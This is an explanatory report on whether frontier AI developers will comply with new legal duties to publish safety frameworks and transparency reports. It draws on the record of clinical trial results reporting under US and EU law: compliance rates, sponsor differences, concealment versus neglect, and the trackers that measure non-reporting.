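# Will AI developers publish legally required decision logs? Evidence from clinical trial reporting

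## What trial-reporting laws and AI transparency laws require

A clinical trial assigns people to a treatment, such as a drug or medical device, and measures what happens to their health. The United States and the European Union have long required a trial's sponsor (the company, university, hospital or agency responsible for it) to post a summary of the results on a public registry, whether or not the treatment worked. Since January 2026, newer laws have put a comparable duty on the developers of the most powerful AI models. When they release a model, they must publish how they assessed the risk that it could contribute to a catastrophe, and what they found.

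Developers' own record is less than a year old, so it is hard to judge from it whether they will comply. Trial sponsors have a much longer record. Congress passed the main American trial-reporting law in 2007, and many sponsors have since posted their results late or not at all. Their record is relevant because both kinds of law require a private body to post findings on a public site by a set date, even if those findings may hurt it. Until the findings are posted, outsiders can learn very little from the silence, because a sponsor with an unposted trial may have a failed drug or merely an overworked office.

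Publication is also the main tool of the new AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature described "a very light-touch approach" in which transparency is the means of ensuring safety. Besides the published documents, the act provides for critical safety incident reports, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If developers do not publish, the law loses much of its intended effect.

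### What a trial sponsor owes

The American reporting duty comes from section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, or FDAAA. A 2016 rule fills in the details. *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) gives the rule's current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Each trial has one "responsible party", normally the sponsor. The sponsor can pass the duty to the principal investigator, the scientist who directs the trial, but only if the investigator controls the data, has the right to publish the results and can meet all the rule's requirements.

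The rule covers controlled trials of drugs, biological products and devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It excludes phase 1 drug trials, which mostly test safety and dosage, and small feasibility studies of devices. For trials with a primary completion date before January 18, 2017, sponsors had to report results only for products the FDA had approved or cleared. For later trials, they must report results for unapproved products too. The change matters because a drug that fails in its trials usually doesn't get approved.

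Results are due one year after that primary completion date, the day on which researchers last examined or treated a participant to collect data on the trial's main outcome. This deadline applies even if the sponsor stops the trial early. A sponsor that is seeking approval for a new product, or may seek it later, can file a certificate before the deadline to delay the results for up to two years from the filing. Even a company that files at the last moment must therefore report its main results within about three years of primary completion. A sponsor can also request an extension for good cause or, in extraordinary circumstances, a waiver. After receiving the results, the National Institutes of Health has 30 days to post them on ClinicalTrials.gov, the registry that its National Library of Medicine runs.

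The rule specifies exactly what the sponsor must report. The sponsor must fill in a table of how many participants started and finished in each arm (a group that receives the same treatment), and another of their age, sex and other characteristics at the start. For every primary and secondary outcome, it must give the measured values, the unit, the number of people analysed and the results of the statistical tests it had planned and carried out. Three more tables cover harms: serious adverse events, other adverse events that affected more than 5 percent of any arm, and deaths from any cause. The sponsor must also disclose whether it has an agreement that restricts the investigator from discussing or publishing the results.

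The statute alone required less than the 2016 rule. LexBlog's *Compliance deadlines for new ClinicalTrials.gov requirements explained* (2016) lists the statute's requirements as participants' characteristics, primary and secondary outcomes, a contact point, the agreements just mentioned and adverse events. The 2016 rule added the protocol (the sponsor's plan for the trial), its amendments and the statistical analysis plan. Readers can use these documents to compare what the sponsor intended to measure with what it reported.

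In Europe, the duty comes from Article 37 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 31, 2022, according to European Sources Online. The article, in the chapter *Start, End, Temporary Halt, and Early Termination of a Clinical Trial*, gives the sponsor one year from the end of the trial in all the member states concerned to submit two summaries, "irrespective of the outcome". One is a scientific summary, whose contents an annex prescribes, and the other must be understandable to laypersons. Because the European deadline runs from the end of the trial and the US deadline runs from the last measurement of the main outcome, the sponsor of a trial with a long follow-up can owe its main results in the United States well before it owes a summary in Europe.

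A sponsor may take longer than a year if the protocol gave a scientific reason in advance and named a later date. CCMO, the Dutch trial regulator, gives the example in *Summary of results* of a trial that is still running outside the Union, where analysing the European data alone would make little sense. If the trial was meant to support an application to sell the medicine, the applicant must also submit the full clinical study report within 30 days of the end of the authorisation procedure. All of this goes into the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), a database that is public except where secrecy is justified on grounds such as personal data or commercial confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *Clinical trials*. Britain now has a similar duty. Under rules in force since April 28, 2026, sponsors of medicine trials have 12 months from the end of the trial, according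 to the Health Research Authority's *Publishing trial results*.

### Decision logs and event logs

The AI laws use different names for the records they require. The American statutes use "frontier AI framework" and "transparency report", and the European code of practice refers to frameworks and model reports. Here, "decision log" means any record that an AI developer must by law publish about how it assessed risks and decided to release, use or restrict a model, or to change its own safety rules.

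Decision logs and event logs are both often called "logs", but people write decision logs, usually before or at a release, while systems generate event logs automatically as they run. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers event logs. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric traits, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database against which the system checked its input, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

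*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says such logs usually contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, and argues that they miss many failures in how people delegate work to a system and supervise it. The logs also contain nothing about the developer's reasoning before release. An event log might show that a hiring system ranked a certain application low on a certain morning, but not whether anyone at the developer had worried about the system's rankings or why the company decided to release it.

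Article 12 does not require anyone to publish event logs either. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*. The article does not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed the duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the start date is August 2, 2028, according to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. When companies begin to keep these logs, how diligently they do so will not be evidence of whether they would publish decision logs.

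### What counts as a decision log in current law

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). Its main provisions are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

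A large developer must write, follow and publish a safety framework, which states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

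The framework is much like a trial protocol. The responsible body writes the plan and must follow it, and outsiders can compare the later record with it. Under SB 53, that record is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must give only the company's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. They need not discuss the model's dangers. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer may include this information in a larger document such as a system card, the technical report that many companies already publish with a model.

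This text is weaker than the trial rule in two ways. First, it requires "summaries" without prescribing a form, whereas the trial rule requires tables with units and numbers of participants. A developer could comply with fifty pages or try to comply with one paragraph. Second, the developer must publish a justification when it changes its framework, but no clause requires it to explain why it judged the test results good enough for a release. A conscientious company would probably include that explanation among the "other steps" it took under its framework, but a less conscientious one could report its results without explaining the decision.

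New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and then rewrote much of it to match California's law. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, opens with findings that the major developers already published frameworks but that not all of them gave "consistent and sufficient" information, which is why legislators no longer trusted voluntary practice. The duties are nearly word for word those of California's SB 53. One difference is that New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also gave a state office the power to add publication requirements by regulation, so the office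 can require more detail without a new statute.

Illinois's SB 315 repeats the framework and transparency report requirements and adds an independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor each year to examine whether it complied, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a redacted copy and a summary of the findings on its website. The risk summaries in its transparency reports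 must also be machine-readable, which should make them easier for outsiders to collect and compare.

In the European Union, the rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers must comply with the rules, but they can choose whether to show this by following Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Signatories commit to adopting a safety framework and to reporting each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, before they place the model on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's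 list of commitments. They promise the public only summarised versions, and only "as necessary". Under a separate chapter, signatories fill in a form on how they built each model and keep old versions for at least ten years, as A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* describes, but this is technical documentation and not an account of a decision.

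The table compares these duties, based on the statutory texts from California, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, and on the European commitments as described above. It also includes the confidential records, although strictly only a published record is a decision log.

| Law | Record | Who owes it | Deadline | Who sees it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Standing duty, with a review at least yearly | Public | January 1, 2026 |
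| SB 53 | Changed framework and justification | Large frontier developers | 30 days after a material change | Public | January 1, 2026 |
| SB 53 | Transparency report | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | Before or at release | Public | January 1, 2026 |
| SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | State Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
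| RAISE Act (New York) | The same four records | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but the state must agree to any other schedule for internal-use summaries | Public for the first three; a state office for internal-use summaries | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Transparency report | As in SB 53 | Before or at release | Public | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another schedule that the state agrees to | State emergency management agency | January 1, 2027 |
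| SB 315 | Safety framework, with justified changes | Large frontier developers | As in SB 53 | Public | January 1, 2028 |
| SB 315 | Independent audit report | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit; publication within 30 days of receipt | Public, in redacted form | January 1, 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework and model report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Model report before the model goes on the market | AI Office; summaries for the public as necessary | August 2, 2025 (enforcement from August 2, 2026) |

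In early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws whose publication duties are in force. The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it sets later start dates for the framework and the audit. It sets no separate date for transparency reports, so that duty begins when the act takes effect. Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarize assessments made under their frameworks a year before it requires them to have frameworks. This should cause little trouble, since companies of that size already need a framework for California.

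### What the public sees and what only an authority sees

The summaries of risks from internal use are the main part of the record that the public can't see. A developer may run a powerful model inside the company for months, to write code or do research, and the state laws require the developer to send a summary of the risks to a state office every quarter. New York's act directs its office to set up a confidential channel for these summaries and exempts them from the state's public records law. (The exemption cites the wrong section of the act, which looks like a drafting error.) Illinois has a similar exemption, which also covers the auditor's working papers and any unredacted audit report the state holds.

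The split between public and confidential records limits what outsiders can learn about compliance. A journalist can see that a transparency report is missing from a developer's website on the day of a release, but only the developer and the Office of Emergency Services will know if a quarterly summary never reaches the office. Outside measurements of compliance therefore cover only the published records, and they could be high even if developers comply poorly with their confidential duties.

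The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, which the New York and Illinois acts define as making it available to a third party, unless that party is mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. So a developer that tests a model, finds something alarming and keeps the model in-house doesn't have to publish a report on it, though the finding may appear in a confidential summary. American trial law had a similar gap until 2017, when it began to require results for products without FDA approval too. A drug company must now post the results of a bad trial even if it abandons the drug.

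## How much of the required trial record was published

Researchers have measured compliance with the trial-reporting laws since at least 2012, and the main rates they report range from 2 percent to more than 90 percent. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers chose to count, though sponsors' behavior also varied by country and year.

Researchers have used three measures of how much of the required record was published. The on-time rate is the share of due records that sponsors posted by the deadline. The ever-reported rate also counts records posted late, so it is never lower than the on-time rate, and it tends to rise the longer researchers wait before counting. The complete rate is the share of due records that sponsors posted with all the required content. Researchers use it least often because someone has to read the documents to calculate it.

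### One group of trials, several rates

*Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, the first study of CTIS, the newer European registry, shows how much the reporting rate depends on the measure used. Its lead author, Till Bruckner, founded TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting. The study covers the first 234 trials in phases II to IV (from early tests of whether a drug works to studies of drugs already on sale) that owed results on the registry. By November 2025, sponsors had reported 116 of them fully and on time and another 20 late, leaving 98 without full results. Health Action International (2026) broke down the 98 in a letter to regulators on behalf of 20 health groups. Of these, 47 had no scientific results document, and another 47 had one that lacked the number of participants, the data for a main outcome, or both. The remaining 4 had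 full scientific results but no summary for laypersons.

Sponsors had therefore posted a scientific document for 187 of the 234 trials, an ever-reported rate of 80 percent. They had posted full results for 136, a complete rate of 58 percent. Full results that also met the deadline came to 116, or 50 percent, and this is the figure behind the headlines about half of Europe's trials. The plain on-time rate must lie somewhere between 50 and 71 percent, since the published counts do not show when the 51 incomplete records arrived. The share of trials without full results was 42 percent. (A news summary, STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results*, gives 42 percent as the share *with* complete results, which does not fit these counts.)

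The team looked for only two of the 24 items that the law requires and acknowledged that its 58 percent figure probably overstated compliance, according to Citeline's article *CTIS results in the spotlight*. Citeline sells help with trial disclosure.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs CTIS, has since begun to publish its own figure. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that, by the agency's latest count, fewer than 10 percent of due trials are missing results. This means more than 90 percent have reported results at some point. The comparable figure in the earlier study is 80 percent, so comparing the EMA's figure with that study's headline figure of 50 percent makes the improvement look much larger than it was. Regulators do not appear to check what the documents contain.

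### The American figures

The best-known figures for the first years of the American law come from Anderson and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2015). They identified 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the law very probably covered. Sponsors had reported results for 13.4 percent of these trials within a year of their ending, and for 38.3 percent by September 2013. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, put early American compliance at about one trial in five, citing two cohort studies from 2012 and 2015. They also warned that such estimates may be inaccurate, because outsiders could not easily tell which trials were exempt.

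All of this is now history, because the trials ended before the 2016 rule extended the duty to unapproved products.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published the first large count under the new rule in *The Lancet* in 2020. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had reported about 41 percent on time and about 64 percent at all, so more than a third of the reported results were late. The delay might matter to a patient who had to choose a treatment before the results appeared, though it may not matter to a doctor who looks up the trial five years later.

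The newest official figure comes from an internal analysis by the FDA (2026), which found that sponsors had submitted no results for 29.6 percent of the studies that were past their deadline and "highly likely" to be covered. Sponsors had therefore reported results for about 70 percent, whether on time or late. The agency gave no on-time rate. On March 30, 2026, it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials whose submissions appeared to be missing or unfinished.

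*Examining characteristics of compliant clinical trials*, a doctoral dissertation by Gatewood (2026), puts on-time reporting much lower, at 4.9 percent for 2007–2016, 4.8 percent for 2017–2019 and 2.0 percent for 2020–2024. Its rates are lower because it counts about 104,000 trials as non-exempt, including early-phase and foreign ones. Many of these probably were not required to report to the American registry, so the dissertation is a poor guide to how often sponsors broke the law.

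### The European figures

Goldacre and colleagues examined the older EU Clinical Trials Register in January 2018 and found that sponsors had posted results for 3,601 of the 7,274 trials whose results were due, or 49.5 percent. Compliance was easier to measure under the European rules than the American ones, because the European rules required results for nearly every trial on the register and the main exception, for phase I trials, was easy to apply.

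This rate counts results reported at any time, even late, and it is probably somewhat too high. Another 3,270 otherwise eligible trials had no completion date on the register, so nobody could tell whether their results were due. Sponsors had reported results for only 22 percent of these trials, and if all of them were due, the overall rate would drop to 41 percent. The 2018 figure is also old. The European duty covered trials registered since 2004, but sponsors had until December 2016 to comply, so Goldacre and colleagues measured a backlog about a year after the deadline.

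| Study | Trials counted | On time | Ever reported | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues (US, 2015) | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% | Not measured |
| *Lancet* cohort (US, 2020) | 4,209 | About 41% | About 64% | Not measured |
| FDA (US, 2026) | Number not given | Not given | About 70% | Not given |
| Goldacre and colleagues (EU, older register, 2018) | 7,274 | Not measured | 49.5% | Not measured |
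| CTIS study (EU, data from November 2025) | 234 | 50–71% | 80% | 58% on two items; 50% if also on time |
| EMA indicator (EU, 2026) | All due CTIS trials | Not given | Over 90% | Not checked |

### Which sponsors reported

In the 2018 European data, about half of due trials had reported results, but the rate differed widely by type of sponsor. Commercial sponsors had reported 68.1 percent of their due trials, while non-commercial sponsors, such as universities and hospitals, had reported 11.0 percent. Non-commercial sponsors ran about a third of the due trials but accounted for more than half of the missing results. According to CenterWatch's *Half of EU Clinical Trial Results Not Reported*, 32 major universities had reported none of their trials and 11 drug companies had reported all of theirs.

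The number of trials a sponsor ran mattered about as much as whether it was commercial. Goldacre and colleagues sorted the trials into four groups by that number, and the reporting rate was 18.4 percent in the group with the smallest sponsors and 77.9 percent in the group with the largest. Large sponsors are often drug companies, so the two patterns overlap, but each remained when the researchers adjusted for the other. After adjustment, the odds that a trial had been reported (the chance that it had, divided by the chance that it had not) were about 23 times as high for commercial sponsors as for non-commercial ones, and about 18 times as high for the largest sponsors as for the smallest. The researchers note that such ratios exaggerate the contrast when the outcome is common, so the plain percentages are a better guide to its size.

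They concluded from the sponsors at the top of the table that, under a clear rule covering every trial, "near perfect compliance can practically be delivered". These sponsors are the most relevant group for AI, since the heaviest duties in the new state laws fall on large developers. A forecast based on the average across all trials would mostly reflect reporting by university hospitals.

The gap between companies and universities persists in some places. In France, public-sector sponsors had posted results in registries within three years for 21 percent of the trials they completed in 2021, compared with 69 percent for private sponsors, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), an editorial in a French drug bulletin. It is unknown whether the gap persists on CTIS, because 234 trials were too few to compare types of sponsor.

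Countries differ widely too, even among sponsors of the same type. By May 2021, the most active non-commercial sponsors in Britain had reported 94 percent of their due trials on the older European register, compared with 69 percent in Belgium and 58 percent in Germany. Spain, France and the Netherlands ranked lowest. Nilsonne, Wieschowski and colleagues, in *Results reporting for clinical trials led by medical universities and university hospitals*, found that results were often missing or delayed in the Nordic countries, so wealth and good administration do not seem to be enough. Britain led because its parliament was the only one to press sponsors directly under the older European rules.

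The British success was also narrow. The Health Research Authority (HRA) reported in *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) that, for two thirds of studies completed in 2023, researchers had either not published their results or not told the regulator that they had. These studies ended before Britain's new legal duty began and are not the same set of trials as those on the European register. Still, the contrast fits a concern raised in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* that universities may have improved reporting only for the minority of trials that the EU rules cover.

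Spain had 52 trials with results due on CTIS, more than any other country. Of these, 11 had no results, 9 had a document without key data and 6 had late results, according to TranspariMED's *European health groups demand action on missing clinical trial results*. Spain therefore failed on half of its trials, the same share as the European average. No major country had a perfect record.

### Concealment or neglect

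When the FDA sent its messages in March 2026, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that "companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. The accompanying figure of 29.6 percent does not support this by itself, because the agency did not compare how often sponsors reported good and bad outcomes and did not separate companies from universities.

Drug companies have the best reporting record, which suggests that commercial secrecy is not the main reason trials go unreported. This isn't decisive, because a company could report 95 percent of its trials and hide the 5 percent that would hurt its sales. Finding out whether companies do this requires looking at the results themselves.

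One way to tell whether sponsors are hiding missing results is to look for them elsewhere, since a sponsor that wants to bury a finding is unlikely to publish it in a journal. Goldacre and colleagues took a random sample of 100 trials with no results on the European register and found results for 46 in journals and for 5 in other documents. In *Availability of results of clinical trials registered on EU Clinical Trials Register*, DeVito, Morley and colleagues (2024) did a similar search for a sample of 500 trials. For 23.4 percent, results had appeared elsewhere but not on the register, and for another 23.4 percent they found none anywhere. In both searches, about half of the trials with no results on the register had results elsewhere. A paper does not satisfy the law and is often less complete than a registry entry, but the sponsors that published one were probably not trying to hide their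 results.

The other half could still contain a good deal of concealment. Unfavourable results go missing more often, at least in journals. A 2014 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that the odds of publication were 2.8 times as high for studies with statistically significant results (ones that chance alone would seldom produce). But journal editors may prefer positive findings and researchers may not bother to write up dull ones, whereas a registry has no such filter.

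Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for signs of concealment in the American registry. They converted the main results of several thousand phase II and phase III drug trials into a common score, on which 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. If sponsors post everything, the number of results should change smoothly as the score passes 1.96. A sudden rise at that point suggests that some results just below it are missing. They found no notable rise for phase II trials. For phase III trials, which the FDA mainly relies on when it decides whether to approve a drug, they found a statistically significant rise among smaller companies, but not among the ten largest companies or among universities and public agencies.

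A second test compared results across phases. Industry sponsors reported significant results in 45.7 percent of phase II cases and 70.6 percent of phase III cases. Misleading reporting could produce this increase, but so could companies dropping drugs that do badly in phase II. Adda and colleagues linked each drug's trials across phases to estimate how much of the increase came from dropping weaker drugs. For the ten largest companies, this explained nearly all of the increase, and the remaining 3.4 percentage points could be chance. For smaller companies, 18.4 points remained unexplained. The researchers suggest that small firms have more to gain from a misleading record and less reputation to lose.

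This evidence is indirect because Adda and colleagues inferred the missing results from the pattern in the posted ones. The unexplained part for small companies could reflect something other than concealment, such as differences in trial design. Their test would also miss a large company that hid a few very damaging trials. Still, their findings agree with the other evidence. Universities, which left the most trials unreported, showed no sign of choosing which results to post.

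Lack of staff is the best supported of several possible causes of neglect. A sponsor with hundreds of trials can have an office that tracks deadlines, while a hospital with one trial may have to report results only once in a decade. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres, found that 81.5 percent of those with more than 1,000 registered trials had an electronic system for managing compliance, against 27.9 percent of those with fewer than 100. Centres in a federal programme that funds research hubs had a median of 0.60 full-time posts for registration and reporting, and the others had 0.23. The survey did not link staffing to each centre's reporting rate, so the connection is an inference, but it is consistent with the steep rise in reporting rates with sponsor size in Europe.

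Institutions also lose track of who is responsible for reporting. By law the sponsor must report, but in practice the work falls to the scientist who ran the trial or to an administrator. The oldest trials on the European register ended in 2005 and had to report by 2016, and Goldacre and colleagues point out that this person may have changed jobs or retired in that time. The odds of being reported were also about half as high for trials that sponsors stopped early as for other trials. Neglect could explain this, since a disbanded team has nobody to write up the results, but concealment could explain it equally well, because some trials stop when the drug fails.

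Ignorance of the duty probably explained more noncompliance in the early years than it does now. In the CTIS study, sponsors missed the deadline or the content requirements for 118 trials. For 71 of these, they had uploaded something late or incomplete, so they evidently knew by then that they were expected to submit a document. Only the other 47 trials, which had no scientific document, could belong to sponsors unaware of the rule, and EMA had put a lot of effort into explaining it to them.

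This evidence suggests that most missing trial results are missing because nobody did the work of reporting them. A smaller number are missing because someone wanted them unpublished, and these may do more of the damage. Bruckner recalls a case in which governments spent billions of euros on a largely ineffective drug while the results of several failed trials stayed hidden.

### Whether compliance rose over time

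Reporting in the United States very probably improved. The on-time rate rose from 13.4 percent in the early cohort to about 41 percent in the *Lancet* cohort, and the share of trials ever reported rose from 38 to 64 percent and then to about 70 percent. The studies used different methods to select trials, and the 2016 rule made it easier to exclude trials that did not have to report results, which would raise the measured rate even if no sponsor changed its behaviour. But selection is unlikely to explain a threefold rise in on-time reporting. The rise from 64 to about 70 percent is much weaker evidence of improvement, because the FDA's figure may include trials whose sponsors had years longer to report. Gatewood found falling rates, but calculated them using a very broad denominator.

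DeVito and colleagues write that compliance on Europe's older register "has increased substantially over time". It rose most among non-commercial sponsors, which had the most room to improve. As a whole, they had reported 11.0 percent of due trials in January 2018, and by May 2021 the most active of them had reported 55.2 percent. Because the most active sponsors are a favourable selection, the true rise was smaller than the gap between these figures, but it was still large. EMA and the national regulators attribute the improvement to measures they took at the time, such as reminders.

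About half of European trials were compliant in both 2018 and 2025, but the 2018 figure counted any posted results, however late, while the 2025 figure, from CTIS, counted only full results that met the deadline. Because the older register took results in a structured form, while CTIS accepts any PDF, the fairest comparison is between the 2018 figure of 49.5 percent and the 58 percent of CTIS trials with full results at any date. That is a modest gain, and it comes from a small group of trials that were the first to fall due under a new system.

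The rise since then is harder to judge. The share of due trials with no results document fell from 20 percent in November 2025 to under 10 percent in EMA's latest figures, after the agency added e-mail reminders and let national regulators see which trials were overdue. But the latest figures cover many more trials than the November count, and EMA knows which sponsors have extensions, while outside researchers usually do not. A dashboard that a team in Poland is building from the same registry shows a different overall rate, possibly for that reason.

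## Knowing who owes what: coverage rules and public trackers

Two teams can analyze the same registry and get different compliance rates if they disagree about which trials were due to report. Measuring compliance requires a list of the records that ought to exist, and neither the American nor the older European system gave the public a reliable one. Outsiders had to work out what was due trial by trial, from registry entries that were often incomplete. Anyone doing the same for AI developers will have less information to start from.

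### Which trials the American law covers

FDAAA does not cover most of the studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, which held more than 500,000 in July 2024. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) cites a preliminary FDA analysis in which fewer than 15 percent of the studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to fall under the law. The law excludes trials of behavioral therapies and studies that only observe patients.

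To be covered, a trial must test the right kind of product in the right phase and have a link to the United States. That link can be an American site, a product made in the United States and exported for the trial, or FDA permission to test an experimental drug or device. The Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker* (2019) explains that trials begun since January 18, 2017 have a public field stating whether the product is FDA-regulated, and that a "yes" implies at least one of these links. Older entries often lack the field.

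The registry's staff know which trials have the FDA's permission for an experimental product and which trials the law covers, but they publish neither. The Bennett Institute's *Why is this trial due to report?* (2018) criticized the first omission. Before the FDA acts against a sponsor, its staff also review other confidential material, including the protocols in the sponsor's applications. Outsiders can therefore only infer which trials are overdue, and a sponsor they list can reply that the law doesn't apply.

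The FDA has been almost as cautious with its own list. In its 2026 review, nearly two decades after Congress passed the law, the agency publicly described the overdue trials it counted only as "highly likely" to be covered, a phrase that Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) quotes. The agency also did not disclose which years it had examined or how many of the trials tested devices, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

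Delay certificates add uncertainty about the deadline. The public record does not show the exact type of extension, so the Oxford team behind the American tracker adds two years to the ordinary deadline. The rule counts the two years from the day of filing, so the tracker's error favors the sponsor. Califf and colleagues, most of them FDA officials, instead describe the extension as up to two years from primary completion. Suppose a trial reached primary completion on January 1, 2024, and its sponsor filed a certificate that July 1. Its results would be due on July 1, 2026 under the rule, on January 1, 2026 according to Califf and colleagues, and on January 1, 2027 by the tracker's method.

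### Missing dates in Europe

The older European rule was simple, with results due one year after a trial ended, but the recorded end dates were unreliable. A sponsor applied separately in each country where it planned to enroll patients, and each national regulator put its own record of the trial into the EudraCT database. When the trial ended, the sponsor was supposed to notify the regulator, who was supposed to enter the date.

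DeVito and Goldacre (2022), in *Trends and variation in data quality and availability on the European Union*, checked the older register's 97,227 country records for 37,520 trials, as of December 2020. About a quarter of the records marked as completed had no date for the end of the whole trial. In Italy and the Netherlands, more than half lacked one. Of the 13,897 trials with records from several countries, about a third were listed as finished in one country's record and still running in another's. Checking other registries doesn't reliably show whether a trial has finished, since *Reliability of Trial Information Across Registries for Trials With Multiple Registrations* found the same status in every registry for only 90 of 197 trials.

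Some trial records were missing from the register altogether. When sponsors posted results, they stated where they had enrolled patients, so DeVito and Goldacre could check whether each of those countries had a record of the trial. They found 86.5 percent of the expected records overall, but fewer than half of those for France and Norway and only 16.9 percent of those for Romania. Yet Romania had the highest reporting rate in Europe for trials registered in a single country, at 70.4 percent. A league table based on that rate would have ranked Romania first, even though most of its trials seem to have been absent from the register.

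Regulators could not have drawn up a reliable list of overdue trials from this database. The researchers could not tell whether sponsors had failed to send the paperwork or regulators had received it but not entered it, though a shortage of data-entry staff caused one backlog in Britain. Under the newer system, CTIS, campaigners have also done part of the regulators' work. When TranspariMED and other groups wrote to national regulators about missing results, they enclosed lists of the unreported trials each regulator was responsible for.

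Careless record-keeping can also make a sponsor look more compliant. If a trial has no end date in the European register, outsiders can't tell whether its results are late. FDAAA prevents this by counting the deadline from the anticipated primary completion date when the sponsor hasn't entered an actual one. The sponsor has to correct the anticipated date if it is wrong.

### How the trackers work

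A tracker automates checks that a researcher could do by hand for a single trial. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs the two best-known trackers, the FDAAA TrialsTracker and the EU Trials Tracker. Goldacre and DeVito helped to build both and produced several of the compliance rates in the previous section, so those rates share many of the trackers' assumptions.

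The American tracker, which opened in February 2018, starts with a fresh copy of the data on ClinicalTrials.gov. Software tests each entry against the law's conditions. The Bennett Institute published a worked example, a trial that compared two drug combinations for pain in labor. The trial had started in 2014, so the team applied its method for older trials, which relies on the trial site's location because the newer data fields may be empty. The trial qualified because it was a phase 4 drug trial in which researchers assigned the treatments, its purpose was treatment, and its entry named an American site. It also met the date condition because it reached primary completion on January 19, 2017, one day after the 2016 rule took effect.

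Next the software computes the due date by adding one year and 30 days to the primary completion date. The 30 days are included because the registry's staff may need that long to check and post a sponsor's results. Once the due date has passed, the software looks for posted results, then for results the sponsor has submitted but the registry has not yet posted, then for a delay certificate. The labor trial had none of these, so it went on the overdue list.

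The tracker also adds up the fines the FDA could have imposed. According to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, the team uses the maximum fine when the tracker launched, $11,569 a day, starting after a 30-day notice period. It assumes that the FDA sent notice the day after the sponsor missed the deadline. A trial that is 100 days past the end of the notice period adds about $1.16 million to the total. The total is a hypothetical maximum, because the FDA did not send prompt notices to every late sponsor.

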